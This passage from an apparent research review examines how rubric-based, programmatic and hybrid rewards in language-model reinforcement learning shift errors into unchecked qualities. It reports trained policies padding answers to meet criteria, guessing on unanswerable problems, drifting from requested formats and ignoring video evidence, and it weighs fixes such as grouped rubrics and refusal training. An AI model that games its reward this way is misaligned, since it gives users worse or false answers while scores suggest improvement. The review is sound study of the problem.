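| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
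| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The fall in factual correctness comes closest to showing that errors moved to unchecked parts of the output, because the trained policy made more false claims than the untrained model. Its responses were also much longer, growing from an average of about 2,100 characters to 5,800. Among responses to the same prompt at different stages of training, those that met more of the criteria for including content tended to have more incorrect claims (a correlation of 0.20), but not a higher proportion of incorrect claims (−0.01). This suggests that the extra errors came mainly from making more claims, and less from a higher error rate. A limit on length would help with the first problem but not the second.

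The judges' instructions may also have exaggerated the reversal. The judges had to rate conciseness and relevance, among other qualities, and to score a response that listed many items with several mistakes below a shorter, fully accurate one. Many doctors would accept that standard, but it favors the kind of response the untrained model writes. The whole result is harder to attribute to the instructions, because all three judges separately rated the trained policy lower on factual correctness, by 0.55 to 1.11 points.

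The strong judge helped. In medicine, the overall rating without the rubric fell by about 2.3 points after training with the weak judge and by about 1 point with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.7 points with the weak judge and 0.3 with the strong one. Even in the science run with the strong judge, the trained policy won only 37.6% of comparisons on overall quality.

### Presence-based and absence-based criteria

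Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the form of the criteria explains the reversal. They classified 12,956 criteria from 500 prompts with a language model's help. *Presence-based* criteria, which a response meets by containing something, made up 90.2% of the rubrics' total weight. More than half of that weight was for specific assertions, such as the claim that plasma volume rises more than red cell mass during pregnancy. The rest was for lists of items, mentions of topics, safety disclaimers and features of style. *Absence-based* criteria, which a response meets by avoiding false statements or other undesirable content, made up only 8.6%.

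A rubric writer can list the facts a good answer should include, but not every way an answer might mislead. A policy can therefore gain reward by adding relevant-sounding material, and it loses little if some of that material is false. During training, the share of presence-based criteria (those that require including something) that responses met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share for absence-based criteria (those that require avoiding something) fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest rise, from 25.6% to 60.4%, was for safety disclaimer criteria, many of which a stock sentence can meet.

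The checkout report could have the same problem. If its rubric rewards stating the effect, giving the p-value and mentioning a limitation, the policy can meet all three criteria by adding sentences. The headline about revenue would not lower the score unless another criterion penalized unsupported claims.

This explanation is based on correlations. The researchers did not retrain the policy with more weight on absence-based criteria, which would have tested it directly. They also trained only one copy per configuration, so they can't tell how much the results would vary from run to run. Every comparison used a set of models as the reference, not human experts.

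The effect was smaller on HealthBench prompts. The overall rating fell by 0.24 and factual correctness by 0.42, and the judges without a rubric preferred the untrained model on 57% of prompts with a clear winner, compared with 82% in the earlier comparison. The paper links the smaller effect to HealthBench's more balanced rubrics, in which presence-based criteria have 76% of the weight. The balance of the rubrics can't explain the ratings given without a rubric, because those judges never saw the HealthBench criteria and the policy hadn't trained on them. A more likely reason is that the trained policy's answers to these prompts were much shorter, at about 3,400 characters.

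### Higher coverage, lower appropriateness

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) offers a different explanation for the same reversal and tests it by changing the reward. The researchers trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on medical, science, dialogue and writing prompts. They repeated each main run with three random seeds to show how much the results vary by chance. The usual reward was *additive*, meaning a weighted sum of the criteria met.

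They measured the medical policies in two ways, both with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the judge. Doubao-mini had judged the responses during training. *Coverage* is the score on HealthBench's criteria for each individual case, which resemble the ones used in training. *Appropriateness* is the score on a smaller set of HealthBench criteria, none of which were included in the training reward. These criteria reflect a consensus among physicians, such as whether an answer states clearly that the user needs emergency care.

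In the 4-billion-parameter model, additive training raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but lowered appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. In the larger model, appropriateness fell from 62.5 to 29.5. Most of the decline came early in training. In a repeat of the smaller model's runs, appropriateness dropped from 55.8 to 35.9 within the first 50 of 300 steps.

One test prompt was "My baby has a fever." The trained policy replied with almost 11,000 characters and, according to the judge, failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case. One required that any advice to seek emergency care not be so wordy or indirect that it distracts the user from getting help.

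The size of the measured drop depends on the judge. With a judge from the same family as the training judge, the score fell only 8.2 points, from 78.0 to 69.8. With GPT-5.6-luna, from a third family, it fell 19.3 points, from 33.7 to 14.4. The score fell with all three judges. On a separate set of physician labels, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's agreement score was 0.62, compared with 0.65 for the average physician, so its verdicts match physicians' views nearly as well as another physician's would.

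### Testing the reward before training

Before training, the researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases and recorded how the additive reward changed on a 100-point scale. Naming a specific relevant item, without analyzing it, added 7.3 points. Naming only the general topic lowered the reward by 0.4 points, and recommending an unnecessary high-risk test raised it by 0.3. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. Paraphrasing moved the reward by 1.1 points, so changes of about a point are probably noise.

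Under this reward, an answer would score higher if it lost its main recommendation but named one extra item. The effort-allocation models predict that a policy will favor such easy sources of reward, and the test shows that they existed before the policy could learn to use them. The test can't establish whether they caused the later fall in appropriateness, so the researchers had to change the reward and train again to find out.

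### What changing the reward recovered

The proposed remedy, ProRubric, sorts a rubric of 20 to 30 criteria into two to five groups, such as recognizing an emergency or explaining the likely causes. A response earns a group's weight only if it meets every criterion in the group. A language model also rewrites each group as a short description ending with a *failure clause*, a condition that cancels the group's credit whatever else the response contains. In an emergency, the clause might cancel credit for any answer that presents the situation as non-urgent.

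The table compares ProRubric with several variants that isolate its parts. All scores are for the 4-billion-parameter medical model.

| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Additive | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Additive, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| Original criteria in groups | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
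| Original criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| ProRubric without failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 | 10,600 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |
| Additive plus an appropriateness criterion | 34.2 | 33.7 | 10,600 |
| ProRubric plus an appropriateness criterion | 43.1 | 35.3 | 9,200 |

Grouping the original criteria without rewording them recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points lost under additive training. The full method recovered 10.8 points, and coverage was higher than with the additive reward. The failure clauses seem to have contributed about 2 points, which is within the variation between seeds. DeepSeek-V4-Pro both wrote ProRubric's group descriptions and scored the results, which could favor the method. However, in a single run with descriptions by another model, appropriateness changed by less than 2 points.

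Even with ProRubric, appropriateness stayed 17 points below the untrained model's score. The larger model scored 45.8, also about 17 points below its starting level. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes the remaining loss to the reward still being a sum across groups, so adding material can still raise it, and describes ProRubric as still subject to the same mechanism.

Length alone doesn't account for the loss. Halving the limit on response length made the answers 42% shorter but recovered only about one point, and ProRubric's answers were more appropriate than these despite being longer. But the shortened answers were still more than twice as long as the untrained model's, so returning to the original length might help.

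Giving critical criteria three times their usual weight made no difference to appropriateness (25.3). A strong penalty for departing from the untrained model's behavior raised appropriateness to 49.3, but coverage then improved by less than 2 points because the model had learned little. The researchers also trained the model to imitate ready-made answers, each the highest-scoring of six under the same kind of rubric. This raised appropriateness to 66.3, with HealthBench coverage about as good as ProRubric's. Answers can evidently score high on a rubric and still be appropriate. The comparison is loose, though, because the ready-made answers may have been better than anything the model would write itself.

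The additive and grouped policies had the same prompts, criteria and training length, and differed only in how the judge's verdicts were converted into a reward. The additive policy's lower appropriateness therefore comes from its reward, not from training in general.

### Science, dialogue and writing

Medicine is the worst of the four domains. The researchers gave two judges pairs of answers but no rubric, and counted how often each judge preferred the untrained model's answer to the additive policy's, excluding ties and inconsistent verdicts. They also scored appropriateness in every domain on four general criteria: whether an answer deals with the main request first, suits the user's situation, avoids unnecessary or repeated material, and separates supported claims from uncertain ones.

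| Domain | DeepSeek-V4-Pro prefers untrained model | GPT-5.6-luna prefers untrained model | Change in appropriateness, additive | Change in appropriateness, ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 66% | 94% | −28.9 | −15.6 |
| Science | 1% | 90% | −11.2 | −3.7 |
| Dialogue | 24% | 45% | −7.1 | −0.3 |
| Writing | 0% | 1% | +16.0 | +24.3 |

In science, the two judges reached nearly opposite conclusions about the same answers. The trained policy's answers were more complete but less focused. Its score on ResearchQA, a benchmark of scholarly questions, rose from 51.8 to 62.9. But among its answers that DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred, at most 1% met the criterion for avoiding unnecessary material, compared with 35% to 42% of the untrained model's answers to the same prompts. The extra content seems to have outweighed the added length in DeepSeek-V4-Pro's judgments but not in GPT-5.6-luna's.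 A scientist collecting every known method might prefer the trained policy's answers, and one who wants a quick answer might prefer the untrained model's, so it is not clear that training made the answers worse.

Both judges preferred the trained policy in dialogue, though GPT-5.6-luna did so only narrowly. The policy's score on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, rose from 12.9 to 17.3. Appropriateness still fell by 7.1 points, mostly because of repetition and unnecessary material. A user could easily prefer an answer that is better overall despite some padding.

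The clearest result is an improvement in writing. The judges almost never preferred the untrained model, and appropriateness rose by 16 points even though the training reward had no criterion for it. Scores on two writing benchmarks also rose, from 49.2 to 64.6 and from 27.9 to 35.0. Here the listed and unlisted qualities improved together, as they would for complementary tasks in the economic models.

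The edit test explains only some of these differences. Naming an item without analyzing it raised the reward clearly in medicine, slightly in dialogue, and not detectably in science or writing, which fits the severe loss in medicine. But adding relevant, unrequested material raised the reward in all four domains, by 18.9 points in writing and 10.8 in science. If the opportunity to gain reward this way were enough to cause a loss, the loss should have been larger in writing than in science.

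*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* has no firm explanation for the improvement in writing, but suggests that those policies may work new material into the text instead of appending it. The rubrics also differed. The science rubrics had an average of 7.5 criteria per question, some with negative weights, while the others had 27 to 32, all with positive weights. With only four domains, the researchers couldn't separate the effect of the task from the effect of the rubric.

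None of these measures counts mistakes. An answer can be rated less appropriate because it is repetitive, and a judge's preference reflects completeness and style as well as accuracy. The science, dialogue and writing results therefore don't show whether the number of errors not listed in the rubrics went up or down.

### Missing criteria or additive scoring

Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the reversal to criteria missing from the rubric. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes it to the additive reward, which lets a response make up for a serious omission by meeting several easy criteria. The two explanations are compatible, and the medical experiments contain evidence for both.

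The best evidence about additive scoring is the run that grouped the original criteria. It added no requirements, so missing criteria can't explain its 8.9-point improvement in appropriateness. Scores varied widely across seeds, from 31.9 to 38.8, but even the lowest was above the best additive run, at 28.4. The other variants don't separate the effect of additive scoring from that of missing criteria as well. ProRubric's failure clauses can introduce requirements that the original rubric lacked, and a judge that gives one overall score may consider qualities that no criterion mentions.

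The researchers also added the same criterion to every rubric, requiring the response to answer the question asked, stay within its scope and suit the person asking. With the reward still additive, this raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.2 without reducing coverage. That gain of 8.2 points compares with 10.8 from grouping alone. Adding the criterion to ProRubric raised appropriateness to 43.1, a combined gain of 17.1 points, which recovered about 60% of the loss. The combined gain is close to the sum of the separate gains, which suggests that the two changes address mostly different problems.

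This test somewhat favors the missing-criteria explanation, because the added criterion closely resembles what the physicians' criteria measure. But the training judge applied the criterion poorly. A second model reviewed a sample of cases in which the judge had marked it unmet on the untrained model's answers, and considered 52% of those verdicts unwarranted. The criterion recovered 8 points despite being badly applied, so a well-applied one may recover more.

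In science, grouping the original criteria recovered only about 3 of the 11.2 points lost, while ProRubric's rewritten groups recovered 7.5. The wording of the criteria evidently matters there, as well as how the scores are combined. In medicine, 11 points of the loss remain even with both changes and are still unexplained.

For the checkout report, a developer could act on both explanations. If the rubric omits the number of metrics tested, no method of combining scores will reward a caveat about it. If the rubric includes it but the reward is a sum, the policy can skip the caveat and earn points elsewhere. Grouping addresses this second problem, as does multiplying the scores in a hybrid reward instead of averaging them.

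### Random omission, evidence checks and repaired rubrics

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tried to make rubric rewards harder to exploit without changing how the scores add up. At each training step, they removed a new random selection of 30% or 50% of each rubric's criteria from the reward. A shortcut that satisfies one generic criterion, such as opening with a tidy summary, then earns reward only some of the time. All responses in a GRPO group are still scored on the same criteria, so their rewards remain comparable.

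The experiments used GPT-4o-mini as the judge for training Qwen3 models and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to track progress on benchmarks outside the training data. With the full rubric, the stronger judge's score for the 8-billion-parameter medical model peaked at 31.2% and then declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. Removing half of the criteria raised the stronger judge's average score late in training from 28.2% to 30.1% on the medical benchmark and from 50.4% to 57.4% on the science benchmark.

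Dropout hardly changed the peak scores, so it mainly slowed the decline that followed. On the science benchmark, the score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points without dropout. The best dropout setting improved late scores for every model size and subject, but removing 60% of the criteria made the medical policy slightly worse than no dropout. Each condition had only one run. Yang and colleagues also tested a method that gives more weight to the criteria on which a group's responses differ most. It did worse than leaving the rubric alone, at 27.0%, perhaps because it concentrates training on criteria the policy is already learning to exploit. Both judges in this experiment used the same benchmark rubrics, so the gap between them reflects credit given wrongly on the listed criteria. The improvement therefore doesn't show what happened to qualities those rubrics omit.

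Fan and Yoon (2026) measured wrong credit more directly in *MetaRubric*. They took 1,000 responses from training and had GPT-5.5 delete everything that satisfied a particular criterion but leave the generic statements. GPT-4o-mini still credited the criterion in 82.0% of the cases where it had credited the intact response, and a newer judge, GPT-5.4-mini, did so in 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 deleted only generic statements, the judges still credited the criterion in 93.1% and 95.0% of those cases, respectively. Removing the required content therefore reduced credit, but much less than it should have.

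In the MetaRubric reward, the judge gives three scores for each criterion: whether the response satisfies it, whether the required content is present, and whether there is evidence to support it. The lowest of the three becomes the criterion's score. During training, the method rewords unclear criteria and shifts weight toward those the policy often fails. For most tasks, it adds a separate reward based on whether a small model can answer multiple-choice questions using only the response, so MetaRubric is partly a hybrid reward.

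MetaRubric raised accuracy on PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions with known answers, by 6.0 to 20.4 percentage points across three models, compared with GRPO and a fixed judge. It also raised the accuracy score on HealthBench-Hard, a set of difficult medical conversations, by 2.5 to 3.2 points. The PubMedQA result is useful because it doesn't depend on a judge's opinion. But much of the largest gain may reflect a weak baseline. For the model that improved by 20.4 points, a variant of GRPO reached 70.8% without MetaRubric, and MetaRubric reached 72.0%. Fan and Yoon trained each configuration only once, and in one model, removing the evidence checks lowered the HealthBench-Hard score by just 1.2 points.

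Neither method looks for requirements that the rubric's writer never thought of. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) searches for them before training. One model writes a response that meets every criterion but has a serious defect, and another revises the rubric until the response loses credit. In the paper's example, a rubric about the capital of France gives full marks to an answer that correctly names Paris but places it in Asia. The paper reports that policies trained with the repaired rubrics did best in 13 of 15 comparisons with other ways of generating rubrics, which further supports the view that missing criteria cause some of the harm. Given the checkout rubric, the first model might write a report that includes every required item under the headline "New checkout will lift revenue", and the second would add a criterion against claims about outcomes the shop didn't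 measure.

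## Training experiments with a programmatic checker alone

When code alone determines the reward, a change in unrewarded behavior must come from what the check rewards or from training in general. Most of these experiments use mathematics or programming, where an answer key or tests can supply the whole reward. The model lost good behaviors that the check didn't reward in some experiments and gained them in others.

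### Answers to unanswerable problems

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, found the clearest loss. They trained four open models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. A program checked each final answer against an answer key. Every prompt told the model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer.

They then tested the models on problems that can't be answered. One problem gives the average of a run of consecutive whole numbers after someone erases one of them, and asks which number is missing. The original version said that the run started at 1, but the edited version leaves this out, so many answers are possible. A model given the ordinary training assumed without comment that there were 18 numbers, and answered 37.

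Refusals fell in all four models on all three sets of unanswerable questions, by more than 80% in some cases. On UMWP, a set of word problems that people had labelled as unanswerable, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 30% of the time before training and 8% after. Refusals fell because of the reward, which was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or a refusal. Every training problem had an answer, so guessing could raise the reward but never lower it. The models learned to guess, and they kept guessing on problems where any definite answer is wrong.

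This is relocation in the strict sense. The refusal rate on the 600 UMWP test problems fell from 30% to 8%, which means about 130 more responses without a refusal, so a composition effect can't explain the change. The training reward never scored these errors, because the training set contained no unanswerable problems. Shi and colleagues also trained copies of each model the same way but with some unanswerable problems in the data, and most of those copies refused far more often, so training in general isn't the cause.

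The mechanism differs from the one in the economic models, though. The policy stopped writing "I don't know" because guessing earned more reward. Saving effort for calculation doesn't explain the change, since writing "I don't know" takes almost no effort.

The count of unsupported answers may be somewhat too high, because a response counted as a refusal only if its final answer was "I don't know". A response that explained what was missing and then gave a conditional answer counted as a failure.

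The new errors also occur on different questions from the corrected ones, so the relocation rate depends on what users ask. Suppose the training removes errors on 10% of answerable questions (an invented figure) and adds them on 22% of unanswerable ones. If 5% of questions are unanswerable, the relocation rate is about 0.12. If 31% are, the rate reaches 1, and above that share the training increases total errors. Competition problems nearly always have an answer, but the available data are often not enough to answer a business question, such as whether the new checkout page raised purchases.

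### Making refusal part of the check

As a remedy, Shi and colleagues replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones, for which only "I don't know" earned a reward. They used OpenAI's o3-mini to create the unanswerable problems by editing ordinary ones. The table gives refusal rates after ordinary training and after training with this mixture.

| Model | Word problems (UMWP) | Edited competition problems | Factual questions (SelfAware) |
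|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 73% | 1% → 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 2% → 90% | 9% → 99% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 0% → 75% | 1% → 70% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 0% → 1% | 16% → 35% |

The smallest model's average refusal rate hardly changed when unanswerable problems made up 10% of the data, but it reached about 90% when they made up 30%.

This remedy extends the check to refusals. If someone has labelled a problem as unanswerable, code can recognize a correct refusal by matching the phrase "I don't know". A developer could similarly extend the check on the checkout report by including datasets without random assignment and rewarding only the conclusion that the data can't show a causal effect. The policy would then learn about the faults that the developer thought to include. It might also generalize a little beyond them, since the three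 larger models began refusing factual questions after training only on mathematics.

It isn't clear how well the models distinguished answerable factual questions from unanswerable ones, because all five sets of answerable test questions were mathematics. A model that refused almost every factual question would also have scored 99% on SelfAware.

On answerable mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy fell from 90% to 85% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and stayed at 72% on the harder MATH-500. Labeling errors may account for part of this drop. Two of the researchers reviewed a sample of o3-mini's edits and judged 87% correct, so training probably sometimes rewarded the policy for refusing a question it could have answered. The drop was larger when more of the training data was unanswerable. With half of the data unanswerable, Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy fell from about 55% to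 45%.

*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) varies the size of the reward for "I don't know", which trades accuracy against wrong answers. Moderate rewards reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy, particularly in larger models. *Abstain-R1* (2026) also rewards the model for clarifying its refusal, which would be more useful to the shop than a bare "I don't know". Shi and colleagues' four models all date from 2024, so the size of the original effect in current models is uncertain.

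### Overconfidence and instruction following

Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, argue that training against automatic checks has several side effects, including lost refusals, overconfidence and weaker instruction following. They consider such training effective and acknowledge that other kinds of training can have the same side effects.

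Their own experiment is weak evidence that the checks cause overconfidence. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct left 1,136 factual questions unanswered. A version trained only to imitate written reasoning left 102, and a version trained with reinforcement learning left 103. The corresponding counts for a 32-billion-parameter model were 2,492, 76 and 63. Imitation alone therefore removed most of the refusals. If the reinforcement learning started from the imitation-trained models, as it often does, it had almost no further effect.

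Tu and colleagues also measured calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. In the 14-billion-parameter model, it rose from 0.60 to 0.69 with imitation and was 0.68 with reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-R1, a larger model trained with reinforcement learning, had a lower calibration error than its predecessor DeepSeek-V3 (0.32 against 0.50) and answered more accurately. The two DeepSeek models differ in more than one way, but comparing them gives no support to the idea that training against checks generally makes models overconfident. The evidence for the loss of refusals is much stronger, because Shi and colleagues changed only the reward data.

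Tu and colleagues cite studies in which instruction following declined, and one in which it improved when the reward covered the instructions. Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *Learned Reporting Preferences in RLVR Can Conflict with the Current Request*, ran a more controlled test. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K with a reward that required the final answer to be in a box, then asked for the answer after four hash marks instead. Before this training, the model put an answer in the requested place 95% of the time. After training, the rate fell by 35, 36, 70 and 74 percentage points in four runs and rose by 2.5 points in a fifth. The runs differed only in their random seed, so a single run could have shown either a severe loss or a slight gain.

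Nearly all the responses that omitted the hash marks used the box instead. When a program searched the whole response for the answer, there was almost no difference in accuracy between the two training formats, whichever format the prompt requested. But software expecting the hash marks would have found no answer in the responses that omitted them. In a similar test with JSON and XML, however, Chang and colleagues found effects of less than one percentage point in all three runs of another model, OLMo-2.

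They also found that apparent gains in the checked part can be mostly formatting. In a smaller Qwen model, training raised the score from a strict checker by 64 percentage points. When people graded a sample of responses by the answer each one settled on, the estimated gain was only 2 to 5 points. The sample was small, but even at the favorable end of its uncertainty range, better answers accounted for less than half of the 64 points. A relocation rate calculated from the strict checker's count would therefore be less than half the true rate, because most of the errors that training seemed to remove were correct answers in the wrong place.

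### Correct answers that ignore the evidence

A check on the final answer also doesn't cover how the model reached it. In *When Does a Video-Language Model Stop Watching?*, Xu (2026) trained a video model, Qwen3-VL-8B, mainly on whether it picked the correct answer from five options. To test whether the model used the order of events, Xu shuffled the frames and recorded how often its answer stayed the same. The share of unchanged answers rose from about 75–78% early in training to 91%, mostly between steps 16 and 24, and two runs gave nearly the same curve.

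An unchanged answer isn't always a fault, because some questions don't depend on the order of the frames. But the rise suggests that the policy came to rely less on its visual input. A report-writing model could similarly learn to predict typical conclusions about checkout pages instead of examining the shop's data.

Xu then added a penalty for correct answers that shuffling didn't change. At the highest penalty setting, the share of unchanged answers fell to 48%, but accuracy fell from 82% to 55%. Xu interprets most of the lost accuracy as correct answers that the model had been giving without watching. But the reward may also have encouraged wrong answers. A correct answer in the right format earned 1, but the penalty subtracted 2 if shuffling left the answer unchanged, for a total of −1. A wrong answer in the right format earned 0.1. The experiment therefore can't show whether accuracy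 fell because the model lost a shortcut or because the reward favored mistakes.

### Wrong code that predates training

Some errors that appear to have moved to the unchecked part may have been in the checked part all along. Zhang's study of weak programming tests found the same wrong programs before and after training. Zhang also measured whether training with those tests harmed the policy. He trained two copies of a small model on the same tasks with the same random seeds, using the original tests as the reward for one and the much larger test set for the other. Before collecting the data, he registered the main analysis and chose to treat a loss of up to 1.5 percentage points as negligible.

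After 400 training steps, the copy trained on the weak tests solved 0.20 percentage points fewer of the new tasks than the other copy, with an upper bound of 0.75 points on the gap. Both copies had improved on the untrained model, but the copy with the weak tests had earned 8.4 percentage points more reward during training. A developer watching the reward would have overestimated the improvement. If they later inspected the accepted programs, they could have mistaken old errors for ones that had moved.

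In about 12% of GRPO groups with at least one program that passed the original tests, every such program failed the larger set, so the algorithm could reinforce only wrong programs. Even so, Zhang found no growth in the share of rewarded programs that failed the larger set, either when he repeated the experiment with two other small models or when he trained new copies of both for 800 steps. For one of the two models, he did too few of the longer runs to rule out a slow rise.

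Weaker tests may have harmed training on particular tasks. On the tasks where the original tests were weakest, the first model gained 1.6 percentage points less from training with them than with the larger set, but another model showed a difference of similar size in the opposite direction.

Zhang's explanation fits errors that a check wrongly accepts, but it can't explain why refusals became rarer in the same models after training. His experiment also doesn't measure the unchecked parts of a program, such as its readability, because both sets of tests assess only what the program does. For the checkout report, a developer should look for the same misreadings in the untrained model's reports before blaming training for them.

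### Coding agents that test their own work

Training against tests can also improve a habit that the reward doesn't score. In *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super*, Mehta and Chen (2026) trained this 120-billion-parameter open model from NVIDIA to change code in real software projects. The model earned a reward only if its finished code passed every hidden test. The reward didn't depend on whether the model had tested its own work along the way.

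In one task, the model had to make a program read login settings from a new entry. The untrained model looked up the entry under the wrong name. It ran the existing tests, none of which covered the new entry, and reported that the change worked. The trained model made the same mistake at first, but then wrote a temporary test, saw it fail, traced the cause and corrected the code.

This habit became more common across all attempts on SWE-bench Pro V2, a benchmark of software changes. The table shows this increase and results on several benchmarks. A harness is the program that runs the model and gives it tools.

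| Measure | Untrained | Trained | Change (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes its own test or scratch file | 14.3% | 32.6% | +18.3 (15.7 to 20.9) |
| Runs tests after its last code change | 83.9% | 91.9% | +8.0 (5.7 to 10.2) |
| Solves SWE-bench Pro V2 tasks | 86.9% | 92.1% | +5.2 (3.3 to 7.1) |
| Solves Terminal-Bench 2.1 tasks, harness used in training | 63.9% | 70.3% | +6.3 (2.4 to 10.6) |
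| Solves Terminal-Bench 2.1 tasks, different harness | 65.8% | 67.4% | +1.6 (−2.2 to 5.4) |
| Solves DeepSWE tasks | 27.9% | 32.6% | +4.7 (−0.7 to 9.8) |
| Solves SWE-bench Verified tasks | 73.3% | 72.8% | −0.5 (−2.7 to 1.8) |

The improvement carried over clearly to two benchmarks, but it was uncertain on DeepSWE, absent on SWE-bench Verified, and much smaller on Terminal-Bench when the model worked in an unfamiliar harness. None of the intervals establishes a decline. These benchmarks also use hidden tests, so the scores only show how well training carried over to new tasks with the same kind of check. They don't measure whether the code became easier to read or maintain, which would require reviewing the code.

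The changed testing habits are better evidence about unrewarded behavior, but they come from a single training run, and Mehta and Chen work for Surge AI, which built the training tasks. The habits probably changed because a model that tests its code finds more of its mistakes, passes the hidden tests more often and so earns more reward, which makes testing and correct code complements in the terms of the economic models.

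The result also casts doubt on the assumption that the model has a fixed effort budget, since more testing would then have meant less of something else. A coding agent can keep working until it reaches a limit set by the developer. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) describes another coding model whose conversations and reasoning grew longer during reinforcement learning. The reward leveled off as they grew, and the policy eventually became overextended, so a larger budget doesn't guarantee better results.

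A report has both kinds of budget, because the time a model spends on the shop's data can grow while a word limit stays fixed. Refusing lowered the reward during training and became rarer, while testing raised it and became more common. Including the missing caveat about the number of metrics affects the reward only by taking up space, so we can't predict from either experiment whether the caveat would become rarer.

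### Gains and losses outside the trained tasks

Mehta and Chen trained four more versions of the model, each on a different kind of task, with a judge supplying the reward. These experiments test transfer from judged behavior, but code scored some of the results. They trained one version to answer questions about PDF documents and then tested it on AutomationBench, a benchmark of office tasks involving email, chat and spreadsheets. Its pass rate rose from 13.5% to 21.5%, even though it had never trained on such tasks. It looked for the relevant spreadsheet more often, whereas the untrained model tended to give up or invent the data.

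The same version broke at least one of the task's rules in 40.0% of tasks, up from 34.7%. This could have the same cause as the gain, because a model that finishes more tasks has more chances to break a rule. Another version had trained on office tasks with a reward that fell to zero or below whenever it made a forbidden change. Its pass rate rose more, from 14.8% to 27.5%, while the share of tasks with a broken rule fell from 37.3% to 32.5%. The two versions also trained on different tasks, so the contrast doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty. But it is consistent with Shi and colleagues' experiment, where the loss disappeared in most models once the reward covered it.

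A third version was trained to satisfy long lists of constraints. Its average score on IFBench, in which code checks whether a response follows precise instructions, rose from 72.3% to 76.8%, but its success rate on one instruction, to indent each line further than the last, fell from 56.9% to 33.3%. It had started putting the lines inside a code block more often, and the markers that open and close the block aren't indented.

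## Training experiments that combine a checker with a model judge

If training against a check makes a model neglect whatever the check doesn't cover, a hybrid reward is an obvious remedy. In the earlier worked example, though, a misled judge did more harm than having no judge. In several experiments from 2025 and 2026, researchers trained models on hybrid rewards or similar ones. The models usually gave more correct answers, but few of the researchers measured anything that the reward left out.

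### Four questions about a hybrid-reward study

To tell whether total error fell or only moved, a reader can ask four questions about the experiment:

- *Was there a run with the check alone?* This reveals what the judge added.
- *Was there a run with the judge alone?* This reveals what the check added, including whether it stopped the policy from exploiting the judge.
- *Did the researchers measure qualities outside the reward?* If not, errors could have moved there unnoticed.
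- *Who did the measuring?* A model similar to the training judge may overlook the same faults, so human experts or an unrelated model are better.

### Ranking answers within the check's verdicts

Tao and colleagues proposed the banded reward HERO in *Hybrid Reinforcement*. Suppose the policy writes five answers to a problem. The check accepts two, which the reward model scores 3 and 9, and rejects three, which it scores 2, 6 and 10. HERO rescales these scores so that the accepted answers receive 0.95 and 1.05 and the rejected ones receive −0.05, 0 and 0.05. The answer that the reward model scores highest is wrong, and it receives 0.9 less than the lower-scoring accepted answer.

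If the policy had written only the three wrong answers, the check alone would have provided no training signal, but HERO would still have ranked them. If HERO keeps standard GRPO's step of dividing by the group's standard deviation, scores of −0.05 and 0.05 would become about −1.2 and 1.2. That gap is as strong a signal as the difference between right and wrong in the group of five. In that case, the narrow bands limit the reward model's influence only when a group contains both right and wrong answers.

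Tao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 2,000 mathematics problems and ran both comparisons needed to evaluate a hybrid. In each cell of the table, the first number is average accuracy on four tests that code can mark. The second is average accuracy on two tests that are hard for code to mark, where GPT-4o compared each answer with a reference. Before reinforcement learning, the model scored 48.2 on the first group of tests and 47.1 on the second.

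| Reward | Trained on easy-to-check problems | Trained on hard-to-check problems | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 56.4 / 54.6 | 55.1 / 53.7 | 55.1 / 54.0 |
| Check only | 58.3 / 57.1 | 47.4 / 54.2 | 56.1 / 58.9 |
| HERO | 62.0 / 66.3 | 56.8 / 56.5 | 58.8 / 64.1 |

HERO did best in every column. Its margins were smaller with a weaker model, OctoThinker-8B, where it beat the better of the two baselines by about 2 points when training on easy-to-check problems. The reward-model-only scores on all four easy tests are identical in the last two columns of the published results, which looks like a copying error.

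HERO's accuracy depends heavily on how it combines the scores. When Tao and colleagues used a weighted average of the check and the reward model instead, accuracy was between 55.9 and 58.7 on the easy tests and between 60.2 and 61.4 on what appears to be HardVerify-Math, one of the two hard tests. The check alone scored 58.3 and 61.0, so averaging in the reward model gained almost nothing. HERO scored 62.0 and 73.2.

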